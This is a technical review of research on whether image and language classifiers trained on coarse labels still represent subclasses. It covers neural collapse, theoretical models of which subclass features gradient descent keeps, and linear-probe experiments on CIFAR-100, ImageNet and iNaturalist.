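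MSDR = (average D_ij for different subclasses in the same superclass) / (average D_ii)

A ratio near 1 indicates no visible subclass structure. In the bus and bicycle example, a gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.01 give a ratio of (0.01 + 0.0002)/0.0002 = 51.

In one version of the experiment, half of the superclasses contained two clusters with similar centres, and the researchers varied the degree of similarity. Subclass structure appeared only when the two clusters were different enough, which agrees with the results on CIFAR-100. The ratio also increased with the number of input dimensions and with the width of the hidden layer. Gilboa and Gur-Ari similarly found that a linear head can better identify the subclasses from the features of wider networks. Yang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can keep clusters with the same label apart in a simplified network of this kind.

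The architecture matters too. DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18 on the merged CIFAR-10 classes, but VGG-18, an older design that lacks the other two's shortcut connections, did not. In VGG-18, the distances between classes that had been merged together became small at almost the same time as the distances within each original class, and reached nearly the same level. Yang and colleagues call VGG a counterexample to some extent and say that the reason requires further exploration.

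However, the distance tables alone don't show that the VGG features had lost the subclasses. Suppose the features have 512 coordinates, each of which varies independently within a subclass with standard deviation s, and two subclass means are 10s apart. The average squared distance is 2 × 512 × s² = 1,024s² within a subclass and 1,124s² between the two. These differ by only about 10%, so they would look almost the same on a heatmap. But a linear classifier using the projection onto the line joining the two means would again make about three errors in ten million. The VGG result therefore shows only that the gap between subclasses was small compared with the total spread, and a probe might still detect it.

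VGG networks can also be sensitive to the classes in their training data. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) found that one change to the training data improved clustering in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

The training settings also affected how pronounced the subclass structure was, though Yang and colleagues left the reasons for later work. They trained the ResNet-18 with every combination of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three weight decay strengths (0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005). Eight of the nine combinations reached very low training error, and the exception paired the highest learning rate with the strongest weight decay. In the Gaussian experiments, however, weight decay made no difference to the distance ratio. It would therefore be hard to predict from the training settings alone how clearly a network separates its subclasses.

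### Whether longer training would erase it

The theory of collapse describes where training eventually leads, so 1,000 epochs may be too few to remove the subclass structure. Yang and colleagues claim only that the structure survives a normal amount of training.

When they made the labels finer instead of coarser, they again found that the content of the pictures shaped the features before the labels did. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, which gave 20 labels but no systematic difference between the halves of a class. Early in training, the features moved towards ten groups, one for each original class. By the end, the features had separated according to the 20 labels, but the two halves of a class were still closer together than unrelated classes were.

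In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) followed this process for much longer, training small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on three artificial languages for 10,000 epochs. In the simplest language, each input was an identification number, a colour variant such as "dark red" and a shape variant such as "small circle". The network had to predict the basic colour and shape, such as "red circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight labels, with 800 training examples in total.

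At regular points in training, the researchers compared the similarities between the network's features with two idealised patterns. In one, similarity depended on how many attributes two examples shared, so a red circle was more similar to a red square than to a blue star. In the other, it depended only on whether the two examples had the same label. By epoch 30 the features resembled the attribute pattern, and in some models the correlation came close to 1. That correlation then declined, while the correlation with the label pattern kept rising. Both the early attribute structure and the later collapse were strongest in the largest models.

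The same rise and fall appeared in the two more complex languages, but the collapse was less complete. In one, 100 combinations of categories occurred with unequal frequency, and the similarity between labels still varied somewhat in the final features. In the other, the relevant word depended on a nested grammatical structure. The attribute pattern peaked later there, and narrow models with 8 or 16 features retained more of it than wide ones.

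Zhao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the earlier image experiments, and that structure from the inputs is a passing phase before collapse. The evidence is indirect for coarse labels, however, because the labels in their languages are finer than the attributes, as in the experiment with 20 labels. The resemblance that faded was between examples with different labels, whereas subclasses inside a coarse label are differences between examples with the same label.

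What a complete collapse would destroy depends on the training labels. Examples with eight labels would collapse to eight points, arranged as the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional relative of a triangle or tetrahedron). A linear classifier can separate any set of a simplex's corners from the others, so it could still identify the colour of every example without error, even though red circles would be no closer to red squares than to blue stars. If the network had instead learned only the label "red", a perfect collapse would make red circles and red squares indistinguishable.

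A correlation over all pairs of examples also mostly reflects the large differences between labels. It could fall substantially while small, readable differences remained, just as NC1 can.

One also cannot compare the lengths of the two sets of experiments by counting epochs, because the datasets differ in size. Training on the simplest language took 10,000 passes through 800 examples, or 8 million presentations. The longer run on merged CIFAR-10 classes took 1,000 passes through 50,000 pictures, or 50 million presentations.

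The eventual outcome can depend on the architecture, as in a simplified model that Zhao and colleagues analysed. The model adds up a vector for each input word and rescales the sum to length 1. Under certain assumptions, the first step of gradient descent moves its features towards the attribute pattern, although the best solution depends only on the labels. Without the rescaling, training converges to features that still reflect the attributes. Whether the subclasses in a coarse-trained ResNet would disappear after enough training is unknown.

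### Networks that collapse less

Yang and colleagues chose to study collapsed networks, but ordinary training often stops well before collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 trained on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and in the language model BERT trained on two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Researchers use all four datasets to study groups within labels. NC1 did not approach zero on any of them, even after more than three times the standard number of training steps. Its values on training and held-out examples were within a factor of ten of each other.

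Some of the networks that Papyan and colleagues trained also kept a lot of variation within classes. Zhu and colleagues point out that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in those experiments was around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for the reduced version of ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier therefore has much more room for subclass differences than the collapsed networks in the merged CIFAR-10 experiment. But its subclasses may still not be readable, because most of the remaining variation may be within each subclass.

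*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. It found that differences within a species persisted after extensive training and lay in directions perpendicular to the differences between species, so a probe can read them without interference from the species label. This model is only loosely comparable to a classifier with arbitrary coarse labels, because it learned from the text of the names, which already contains the taxonomic hierarchy.

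An earlier layer may still represent a subclass that the last layer has lost. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows theoretically that, in a simple non-linear network under supervised training, lower layers can learn a subclass feature that the final layer doesn't represent. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between layers in their transformers. The label pattern was generally strongest near the output, while the attribute structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

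## Why some subclass features are learned and others lost

Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18 represented airplanes and dogs separately even though they shared a label, but its representations of bicycles and motorcycles, which shared another label, overlapped. Three groups have proved which subclass differences training keeps in simple networks, and their results seem to conflict. In the first model, gradient descent (adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce the loss) separates subclasses that share a label. In the second, it produces a network that barely responds to the features that identify subclasses. In the third, some solutions keep the subclass and others lose it, and the solution with the smallest weights loses it.

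### Four clusters and two labels

Yang and colleagues take inputs from four clusters in d dimensions. Each input is the mean of its cluster plus Gaussian noise:

x = μ_p + ξ

The four cluster means have length τ and are at right angles to one another. The noise has standard deviation κ in every coordinate. Two clusters, say buses and bicycles, have the label +1, and the other two have −1.

The network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and its output is the sum of their activations:

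f(x) = Σ_r σ(w_r·x), with σ(z) = z³/3 when |z| ≤ 1

Outside that range, σ continues as a straight line. The activations are the features, and training changes only the weights w_r. The loss for an example with label y is −y f(x)/2, which approximates the two-class cross-entropy loss while the outputs are small.

Yang and colleagues prove that after a certain number of steps, with high probability, the features of two buses are much closer together than those of a bus and a bicycle. The proof follows one neuron's response to the average bus, ζ = w·μ_bus. The derivative of z³/3 is z², so with n training examples and learning rate η, one step changes the weights by

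(η/2n) Σ_i y_i (w·x_i)² x_i

Because the means are perpendicular, almost all the change in ζ comes from the buses, which make up a quarter of the examples:

change in ζ ≈ (ητ²/8) ζ²

The neuron's response to the noise in any single bus picture also grows, but more slowly, by a factor of about nτ²/(4κ²d), because only that picture contributes to it. The theorem's conditions make this factor large, so the neuron comes to respond to what buses have in common, and all buses get similar features.

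The difference between buses and bicycles comes from the random initial weights. Under the ζ² rule, a strong response grows disproportionately faster than a weak one. If a neuron's initial responses to the average bus and the average bicycle are 0.2 and 0.1, the bicycle response has reached only 0.14 by the time the bus response reaches 0.5. After cubing, the bus activation is then 43 times the bicycle activation, up from 8 times at the start. About a quarter of the neurons start with a positive response to buses and a negative one to bicycles. In those neurons, the bus response grows while the bicycle response shrinks towards zero.

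Training could have merged the two subclasses. The theorem assumes far fewer examples than dimensions, so there is normally a direction along which every vehicle has the value 1 and every other input has the value −1. If all the neurons pointed in that direction, the network would label every training example correctly and every vehicle would have the same features. But gradient descent from small random weights moves towards a different solution.

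The theorem covers only an early stage of training, when the neurons' responses are still below 1. The model's loss also keeps falling as its outputs grow, so there is no terminal phase in which the features could collapse. The theorem therefore explains how subclass structure arises but not whether it lasts. The proof is also asymptotic. With Yang and colleagues' example settings, one of its conditions first holds when the dimension d is around 10⁹⁰, although their simulations with 512 dimensions showed the same kind of separation.

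### A common feature and many rarer ones

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies superclasses whose members have something in common. For instance, ear shape distinguishes most cats from most dogs, whereas the markings of one breed appear only in pictures of that breed.

In the model, a picture is a set of patches, each a vector. An "easy" picture has several patches with the common feature of its superclass, about as many with the feature of its subclass, and noise in the rest. All the features are perpendicular to each other and equally strong. A "hard" picture lacks its superclass's common feature but contains the subclass feature, along with distractions such as a faint trace of the other superclass's common feature. The network trains only on easy pictures, using cross-entropy. Each neuron responds to any patch whose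 match with the neuron's weights exceeds a threshold, and the network adds up the responses.

Hong and colleagues prove that a network trained on coarse labels reaches a loss close to zero and classifies nearly all new easy pictures correctly, but still puts a substantial share of the hard pictures in the wrong superclass, even after very long training. If the same pictures have fine labels, the error approaches zero on both easy and hard pictures. The result for coarse labels requires each superclass to have a large number of subclasses, k.

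The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, every feature has a small group of neurons that happen to respond to it. These groups are about equally strong for common and subclass features.
2. Each training step strengthens a group in proportion to how often its feature occurs. The common feature is in every easy picture of the superclass, but a given subclass feature is in only one in k. The common group therefore grows about k times faster.
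3. When the common group's response reaches about log d, the network is confident about nearly every training picture. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then close to zero, and growth almost stops. By this point the response to a subclass feature is at most of order (log d)/k.

If there are 20 breeds and the final response to the common feature is 10, the response to one breed's feature would be about 0.5. Fine labels remove this imbalance because a breed's feature is as frequent as the common feature in pictures of that breed.

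This result is weaker than class collapse. It limits the size of the network's response to a subclass feature, but a linear probe may still be able to read a small response. The hard pictures also test whether the network can identify the superclass without the superclass's common feature, not whether the subclass can be read from the network's features.

The restriction to easy pictures, which all show the common feature, also matters. If some training pictures hid that feature, the coarse loss on them would stay high until the network learned something else, and the subclass features would help lower it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their setting exaggerates the effect. They suspect that with a small share of hard pictures, a real network might overfit before it learned the rarer features.

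Their experiments give the theory some indirect support. They trained ResNet-34 networks on photographs of living things from iNaturalist 2021, using labels at different levels of detail, and then trained each network further on the 11 broadest groups. Finer labels in the first round, up to about 1,000 classes, reduced the final error on the broad groups, while randomly assigned labels gave the worst results. The network trained only on coarse labels saw the same pictures and also had two rounds of training, so the coarse labels apparently left some useful features weak or unlearned.

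More images don't necessarily make up for coarse labels. In an earlier version of *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained a vision transformer on a dataset about ten times the size of ImageNet. When they grouped the dataset's labels into roughly 1,000 classes, the network did hardly better on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet alone. Pretraining with the most detailed labels worked best.

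### A loss with more than one kind of solution

The third model uses a supervised contrastive loss, which acts on the features directly. It pulls together the features of examples with the same label and pushes apart the rest. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse this version:

L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Here f(x) is the feature vector, x⁺ is an example with the same label as x, x⁻ is any example, and E is the average over the training data.

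Their inputs have the form

x = yφ₁v₁ + (sφ₂ + μ)v₂ + (an irrelevant feature) + noise

In the illustration, y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and s is 1 for fluffy animals and −1 for others. The irrelevant feature could be a grassy background. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, φ₁ and φ₂ set the strength of the two features, and μ is the average fluffiness of all the animals. The network is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, so the length of Wv₂ measures how strongly fluffiness affects the network's features.

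Every solution that minimises this loss gives identical features to all training examples with the same label. Xue and colleagues prove that some of these solutions still separate the subclasses on new examples, so that a linear classifier can identify fluffiness from the features almost perfectly.

This is possible because the model has far more dimensions than training examples, so each example's noise almost certainly has a direction of its own. Suppose μ is 0 and the subclass feature and the noise both have strength 1. Write u_i for the direction of the noise in example i and s_i for its subclass. One row of W can then be

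r = v₂ − s₁u₁ − s₂u₂ − … − s_N u_N

For training example i, the first term gives s_i and the noise term gives −s_i, so they cancel. A new example has noise in a new direction, so the terms don't cancel and the row returns the subclass. A network can therefore show perfect collapse on its training set while its features still distinguish the subclasses of new pictures.

The row r has length √(N + 1), or about 10 for 100 training examples. A network that ignores fluffiness achieves the same loss without any of those weights. So when μ is 0, Xue and colleagues prove that the loss-minimising solution with the smallest weights has Wv₂ = 0, which is class collapse in the strict sense. When μ is not 0, they show only that Wv₂ is very small and shrinks as the training set grows. A small Wv₂ doesn't prove that a probe would fail, for the same reason that a small NC1 doesn't.

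They also prove that gradient descent can learn the subclass early in training if 1 + μ² > φ₁². The first steps align W with whatever is strongest in the average dog and the average cat. Both averages contain μv₂ and the constant input for the bias b, which counts as a feature of strength 1. Together these have strength 1 + μ², compared with φ₁² for the feature that separates dogs from cats. The network learns fluffiness because the average animal is fluffy, even though fluffiness doesn't help it tell dogs from cats.

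Xue and colleagues have not proved that gradient descent later removes the subclass feature, but this happened in a simulation. The four combinations of class and subclass were well separated at epoch 45, but those with the same class label then merged. The simulation falls outside the theory, because it used 5,000 augmented examples in 2,000 dimensions and the theorems assume many more dimensions than examples. Xue and colleagues conjecture that the feature is lost because gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions, but researchers still disagree about whether it favours the smallest weights in problems of this kind.

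### Subclass accuracy can fall while coarse accuracy rises

Xue and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive loss. At different points in training, they fitted linear probes for the 100 subclasses and measured the probes' accuracy on test images.

Average subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low level. Some subclasses had reached about 80% before the decline. Superclass accuracy never fell, so monitoring only the coarse task would not have revealed that the network was losing subclass information. If a category might later need dividing, it would be worth saving earlier versions of the network and probing those too.

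Some subclass information probably remained. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, Xue and colleagues report 26.1% subclass accuracy for this training loss, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing among the subclasses of the correct superclass.

### Whether the coarse label depends on the subclass

The three theorems are consistent with each other if whether a network learns subclass features depends on whether all the subclasses share an input feature that suffices to predict the coarse label. This is an interpretation across the papers, and none of them tests it directly.

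In the model of Yang and colleagues, buses and bicycles share no feature, so the network must respond to both cluster means to recognise all the vehicles. In the other two models, a shared feature identifies the superclass, so the network can ignore the subclass.

When two subclasses share no feature, the network has to detect both, but it doesn't have to distinguish them. A neuron that points halfway between the bus mean and the bicycle mean detects both equally well. In Yang and colleagues' proof, whether the network distinguishes the subclasses also depends on its random initial weights, which favour one subclass in some neurons and the other subclass in others.

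The two models with a shared feature also differ in whether the subclass feature helps predict the coarse label. In the model of Hong and colleagues, a breed's markings are additional evidence that an animal is a cat, so training strengthens the response to them a little before the gradient shrinks. In the model of Xue and colleagues, fluffiness is equally common in cats and dogs, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The solution with the smallest weights ignores it completely if μ is 0.

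The models differ in several other ways as well:

| | Yang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | None | In every training picture | In every example |
| Does the subclass feature help predict the coarse label? | Yes, and nothing else does | Yes, but the shared feature is enough | No |
| Subclasses per label | 2 | Many | 2 |
| Network | One hidden layer, cubic activation | Two-layer convolutional | Linear |
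| Loss | Linear approximation to cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
| Stage of training | Early | Up to a very long time | Early, and at the minimum |
| Result for the subclass | Separate clusters | Very weak response | Learned early, absent at the smallest-weight minimum |

Any of these differences could contribute to the different results, and the number of subclasses is an obvious candidate. Hong and colleagues argue that the common feature has an advantage of about k, which is only a factor of two when a label covers two subclasses. The merged CIFAR-10 classes might therefore have stayed separate partly because each superclass contained so few.

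Yang and colleagues' experiments with artificial data come closer to a controlled test. They made two subclasses similar by placing both cluster means near a single random centre, which acts as a shared feature. This weakened the subclass structure, even though the network and loss stayed the same. But moving the means closer to the centre also reduces the difference between the subclasses in the input, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the shared feature. Their comparison of official and shuffled CIFAR-100 superclasses also suggests that shared features weaken subclass structure, but it has a similar problem.

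Networks trained on the same superclasses can keep very different amounts of subclass information, so a shared feature can't be the whole explanation. Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 71.8% on the CIFAR-100 subclasses, while Xue and colleagues report 26.1%. The two groups used the same pictures and labels but different networks, training methods and ways of reading out the subclass. At least one of these differences must have a large effect.

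### Broad distinctions come first

If common features grow faster, a network should learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tested this in *Hypernym Bias* on networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, to sort the classes into three groups: 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others. They counted a prediction as correct for the broad category if the predicted class was in the right group, even if the class itself was wrong. For comparison, they sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

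A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 epochs, but took 64 epochs on the random groups. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the WordNet groups, 87.6% on the random groups and 79% on the individual classes. The researchers found the same order of learning in a smaller ResNet, a vision transformer and MobileNet-V3, and also on CIFAR-100 and a text dataset.

Progress on random groups is slow partly because of how accuracy is calculated. A network that confuses two breeds of dog still gets "animal" right, but the two breeds may well be in different random groups. The experiment therefore mainly shows that early mistakes tend to stay within a broad category.

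Malashin and colleagues suggest that classes in the same broad category share frequent features, so the neurons that detect those features are active more often and learn faster. Hong and colleagues analyse essentially the same mechanism. Malashin and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations, but found no sign that the early layers were enough to recognise the broad categories, or that these categories depended less on fine visual detail early in training.

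The "broad distinctions" here are visual and may not match the training labels. In the merged CIFAR-10 experiment, examples clustered by original class before they clustered by coarse label. The shared-feature explanation predicts this order, because airplanes and dogs had the same coarse label but share few features that would identify it.

The networks in *Hypernym Bias* were trained on fine labels, so learning narrow distinctions could still reduce their loss after the sixth epoch. With coarse labels, most of the loss would probably be gone by then, and the remaining gradient would do little to strengthen subclass features. It might still strengthen them somewhat, because accuracy on the broad groups kept improving slightly until the end of training. The pictures that remain hard at that stage may be ones in which the shared feature is faint or hidden, and subclass features could still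 reduce the coarse loss on those pictures.

### Deep, unbalanced and pretrained networks

None of the three theorems applies to a deep network, where an early layer may keep a subclass feature that a later layer discards. The ResNet-18 experiment suggests that the rise and fall also occurs in deep networks, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same as in the linear model.

The theorems also assume that subclasses are equally or almost equally common. The frequency argument suggests that a network would learn rare subclasses less well. If one breed made up 1% of the dog pictures, its feature would occur a hundred times less often than the feature all dogs share, and the response to it should grow about a hundred times more slowly. Xue and colleagues don't analyze unbalanced data, so this is an extrapolation from the balanced case.

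All three analyses start from small random weights, while many practical classifiers start from a network already trained on other data. This difference matters most for Hong and colleagues' proof, which requires common and subclass features to start out about equally strong. In their model, the response to subclass features ends up weak because it doesn't have time to grow. A pretrained network may already respond strongly to bus and bicycle features when coarse training begins, and a small gradient would do little to change that. The network would lose the distinction only if something actively removed those features, such as weight decay or the later decline that Xue and colleagues observed.

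## Reading fine labels from coarse-trained features with linear probes

Nobody can tell from these theorems whether a particular trained network represents buses and bicycles differently. Anyone with some labelled pictures of each can find out by training a linear probe. For each subclass k, the probe computes a score from the features h,

score_k = v_k·h + c_k

and it predicts the subclass with the highest score. The network's own head has the same form.

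A typical study has four steps:

1. Train a network on coarse labels and freeze its weights.
2. Compute its features for a set of pictures that have fine labels.
3. Adjust the probe's weights v_k and constants c_k to reduce the cross-entropy loss on those fine labels.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new pictures.

Malashin and colleagues also tried training the probe alongside the network, without letting the probe's gradients change the network. The probe can then use the whole training set, but the features keep changing while it learns. A probe trained afterwards on a few stored examples per class is fitted to a single state of the network.

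### Controls

A probe's fine accuracy depends on how often it gets the superclass right and how often it then picks the right subclass. Suppose probes on two networks each name the right subclass for 40% of pictures. The first probe always gets the superclass right, then picks the right subclass 40% of the time. The second gets the superclass right only half the time, but when it does, it picks the right subclass 80% of the time. The second network represents the subclasses better. Researchers can measure this separately by restricting the probe's choices to the subclasses of the true superclass.

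Another control is to shuffle the fine labels of the probe's training pictures and retrain the probe. Its accuracy on new pictures should drop to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a leak, such as the same picture appearing in both the training and test sets.

Touvron and colleagues used random labels to measure how much a linear classifier can memorise. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100, split the training pictures of each superclass into two random halves, and fitted a linear classifier to the 40 resulting labels. The classifier was right on only 53.7% of the pictures it was fitted to, while knowing the superclass and guessing the half would give 50%. A linear classifier on these features can therefore barely memorise an arbitrary division of 50,000 pictures. With fewer pictures than features, it could usually memorise any division, so accuracy on separate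 test pictures matters more in small studies.

An untrained network with random weights is also a useful comparison. Its features still depend on the image, so a probe can often recover some information about the fine labels from them. Probe accuracy on the trained network is evidence that training helped only if it exceeds the accuracy on the untrained one.

### From 127 labels to 1,000

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) ran an early test of this kind in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* They used WordNet to merge the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 127, then trained AlexNet, an older and smaller image network, on all 1.2 million pictures with the new labels. WordNet divides some parts of the world more finely than others, so 65 of the 127 labels were still original ImageNet classes. They therefore tested the network on the classes that had been merged.

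One test compared each picture with those whose features were most similar, to see whether they shared a fine class. The coarse-trained network's accuracy was only about 15% lower than that of a network trained on all 1,000 labels. For example, a network never trained on the label "macaque" could still retrieve other macaques for a picture of one.

This nearest-neighbour test is harder to pass than a linear probe because differences in pose or background also affect the distance between two pictures, while a linear probe can ignore them.

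Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same 127 labels with a stronger training recipe and measured both kinds of accuracy. The table gives their results for ordinary cross-entropy training, all tested on the fine labels.

| Dataset and test | Trained on coarse labels | Trained on fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 71.8% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100, linear classifier | 82.3% | 82.7% |
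| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 78.1% | 79.3% |

On ImageNet, coarse training lowered the score by 23 points on the nearest-neighbour test but by only about one point on the linear test. The coarse-trained features evidently contained nearly all the subclass information that a linear head could use, but mixed with larger variation unrelated to subclass. The 65 classes that kept their own labels make up only 6.5% of the test, too little to explain this.

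These probes used the fine label of every training picture, about 1,280 per class on ImageNet. The results show what can be recovered with that many labels, but they are weak evidence of what a few dozen would achieve.

Huh and colleagues trained networks on label sets of between 9 and 918 classes, then retrained only the last layer on all 1,000 classes. Networks trained on coarser labels were less accurate on the 1,000 classes. The number of training classes affected this accuracy much more than it affected accuracy on other tasks, such as recognising scenes.

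### A hidden variable that a probe can miss

Nobody knows exactly how much information about the subclass a photograph contains. Sevetlidis avoided this problem in the synthetic experiment mentioned earlier, where each noisy input carried a strong trace of a sign S (plus or minus) and weaker traces of a level T (1 to 5). The two variables also set the probability of a positive outcome, which rose with T from 0.55 to 0.95 when S was plus and fell from 0.45 to 0.05 when S was minus.

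Some networks learned to predict only which outcome was more likely, which depends on S alone. Others learned to predict the probability itself, which depends on both S and T. Sevetlidis trained narrow and wide versions of each, froze them, and fitted separate probes for S, T, and the pair. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Network | Sign S | Level T | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the likelier outcome, narrow | 100% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
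| Trained on the likelier outcome, wide | 100% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Trained on the probability, narrow | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Trained on the probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Untrained, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |

The first two rows are the closest to coarse training. Dividing the last column by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the probe got the level right when it got the sign right. This ratio is about 37% for both the wide network in the second row and the untrained network, so training seems to have largely preserved information about the level when the network was wide enough to keep it.

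In the third row, the probe for T was right only 27.6% of the time, although the features contained more information about T. The probe for the pair was right 47.7% of the time, and whenever it got the pair right it also got T right. So the same features allowed at least 47.7% accuracy on T.

The arrangement of the features probably explains this. A network that has learned the probability can place the ten combinations along a line, from 0.05 to 0.95. Level 5 is then at both ends and level 1 is in the middle. A linear classifier with five labels can give each label only one unbroken stretch of the line, so it must mislabel level 5 at one end. With ten labels, each combination gets its own stretch.

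A faint trace of T remained even in the first row, where the result was close to chance. The probe for the pair was right 21.2% of the time (95% interval 21.0% to 21.3%), whereas guessing the level with the sign known would be right 20% of the time.

A probe can also fail because of poor optimisation, as Sevetlidis notes, and collapsed features make this more likely. Suppose the bus and bicycle means are 0.0001 apart and the spread within each subclass is much smaller. The probe needs a weight of 100,000 for its score to differ by 10 between them. If its weights start near zero and it takes small steps, or if large weights are penalised, it may never reach that weight. Subtracting the superclass mean and rescaling the features before fitting the probe would avoid this.

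### Species from family labels

Sevetlidis also ran an experiment on iNaturalist photographs. He chose 277 species from 40 families, with 30 training pictures and 10 test pictures of each. He further trained copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on family, genus or species labels. Some copies had the usual 512 features and others a bottleneck of 64. He then froze each network and fitted linear probes, with five runs of each version.

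| Network | Family probe | Species probe | Species probe, given the true family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20.3% | 4.9% | |
| ImageNet training only | 74.6% | 46.2% | |
| Further training on families, 512 features | 78.9% | 42.9% | 49.8% |
| Further training on families, 64 features | 82.3% | 31.5% | 36.6% |
| Further training on genera, 512 features | 77.2% | 49.1% | |
| Further training on species, 512 features | 78.1% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
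| Further training on species, 64 features | 76.9% | 51.5% | |

Probes trained on shuffled species labels scored between 0.2% and 0.4%, about the same as guessing among 277 species. The last column applies the within-superclass control. Guessing there would be right 40 times in 277 (14.4%), because every species has the same number of test pictures. Even the family-trained network with the bottleneck scores well above that, so it has not reached class collapse.

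Training on family labels lowered species accuracy from the untouched ImageNet network's 46.2% to 42.9% with 512 features, so the 42.9% isn't evidence that family labels teach a network about species. With 64 features, the drop was 14.7 points. Accuracy on families rose over the same training. The ImageNet labels are themselves quite fine (many are breeds of dog), so this experiment measures how much coarse training removes from features that were already rich. It can't show how much a network would learn about species from family labels alone.

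Training on coarse labels removes rather little species information from a wide network. This fits the expectation that features learned in pretraining persist unless something acts against them. Probe accuracy drops much more with the bottleneck, and the smaller number of features isn't enough to explain the drop, because 64 features supported 51.5% accuracy after species training. The cause seems to be the combination of limited space and labels that don't reward using it to represent species.

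A probe trained on species can also predict families. Using the untouched ImageNet network, Sevetlidis added up the species probabilities within each family and got 77.8% family accuracy, compared with 74.6% from a probe trained directly on families. Malashin and colleagues found the same advantage when they trained probes on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and scored them on three broad groups. Dividing a category and fitting a new head therefore need not reduce accuracy on the original category.

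### Similarity judgements are a different test

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) report that networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human judgements of similarity better than networks trained on 1,000. This sounds like strong evidence for fine recognition from coarse labels.

The researchers derived the coarse classes from the features of an existing network. They found the direction in which its features for ImageNet pictures varied most, and split the pictures at the median. They then split them again along two further directions, which gave eight classes, and trained new networks from scratch on these labels.

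In the human data, about 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three objects. Earlier researchers had used these choices to build a table of how dissimilar people find each pair of 1,854 objects. Mehta and Bonner computed the same kind of table from each network's features and took the rank correlation between the two tables. The eight-class network agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of the objects. The advantage also appeared in ResNet-50 and two other modern architectures, and with eight hand-defined classes, such as small natural things found outdoors.

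A network can do well on this measure without representing any subclasses. Suppose people find each of 100 animals more like every other animal than like any of 100 vehicles, and likewise for the vehicles. A fully collapsed network puts all the animals at one point and all the vehicles at another, so no probe could tell a dog from a cat on its features. Its table contains only two values, "same" and "different", but the rank correlation with the human table would still be about 0.87.

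The measure also uses the features as they are, so a small difference between subclasses hardly affects it, even if a probe could read that difference perfectly. Mehta and Bonner looked at broad categories such as animals and food separately, but the score for each animal still included its similarity to every other object. Their networks seem to arrange broad groups as people do, but this doesn't show whether a probe could read fine classes from them. Mehta and Bonner say that fine recognition must require learning beyond a handful of broad distinctions.

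### Earlier layers

Researchers can fit a probe to any layer. In a convolutional network, each channel of an earlier layer produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image, and researchers usually average over this grid before fitting the probe.

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* reports a direct test using a ResNet-18 with an extra block of layers on top, trained on the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100. Probes were fitted before and after that block. With standard supervised training, accuracy on the 100 fine labels fell from 33.7% before the block to 29.7% after it, while coarse accuracy showed almost no change, at 53.1% and 53.2%. The block had therefore lost some subclass information without improving performance on the coarse task. Under a supervised contrastive loss, fine-label accuracy fell further, from 36.0% to 25.7%.

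These fine accuracies are far below the 82.3% that Touvron and colleagues measured on the same labels, partly because the networks here recognized the superclasses poorly. Touvron and colleagues' network reached 89.4% on the coarse labels. Dividing fine accuracy by coarse accuracy again gives a rough estimate of how often the subclass was right when the superclass was. This is 92% for their network, 63% for the ResNet-18 before the extra block, and 56% after it. All three are well above the 20% expected from guessing, but the ResNet-18 is still far behind. For the contrastive network's last layer, where fine accuracy was in the mid-twenties, the estimate is 48%, which is also well above chance.

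The paper's theorem about simple non-linear networks suggests how this difference between layers can arise. In its two-layer network, each unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The subclass doesn't help predict the label, so training reduces the second layer's response to it. Once that response falls below the threshold, the output is exactly zero and small changes in the weights no longer affect the loss. The gradient for the first layer's subclass feature is then also zero, so the feature stops changing unless weight decay shrinks it. The paper's experiments confirm that strong weight decay removes the earlier layer's advantage.

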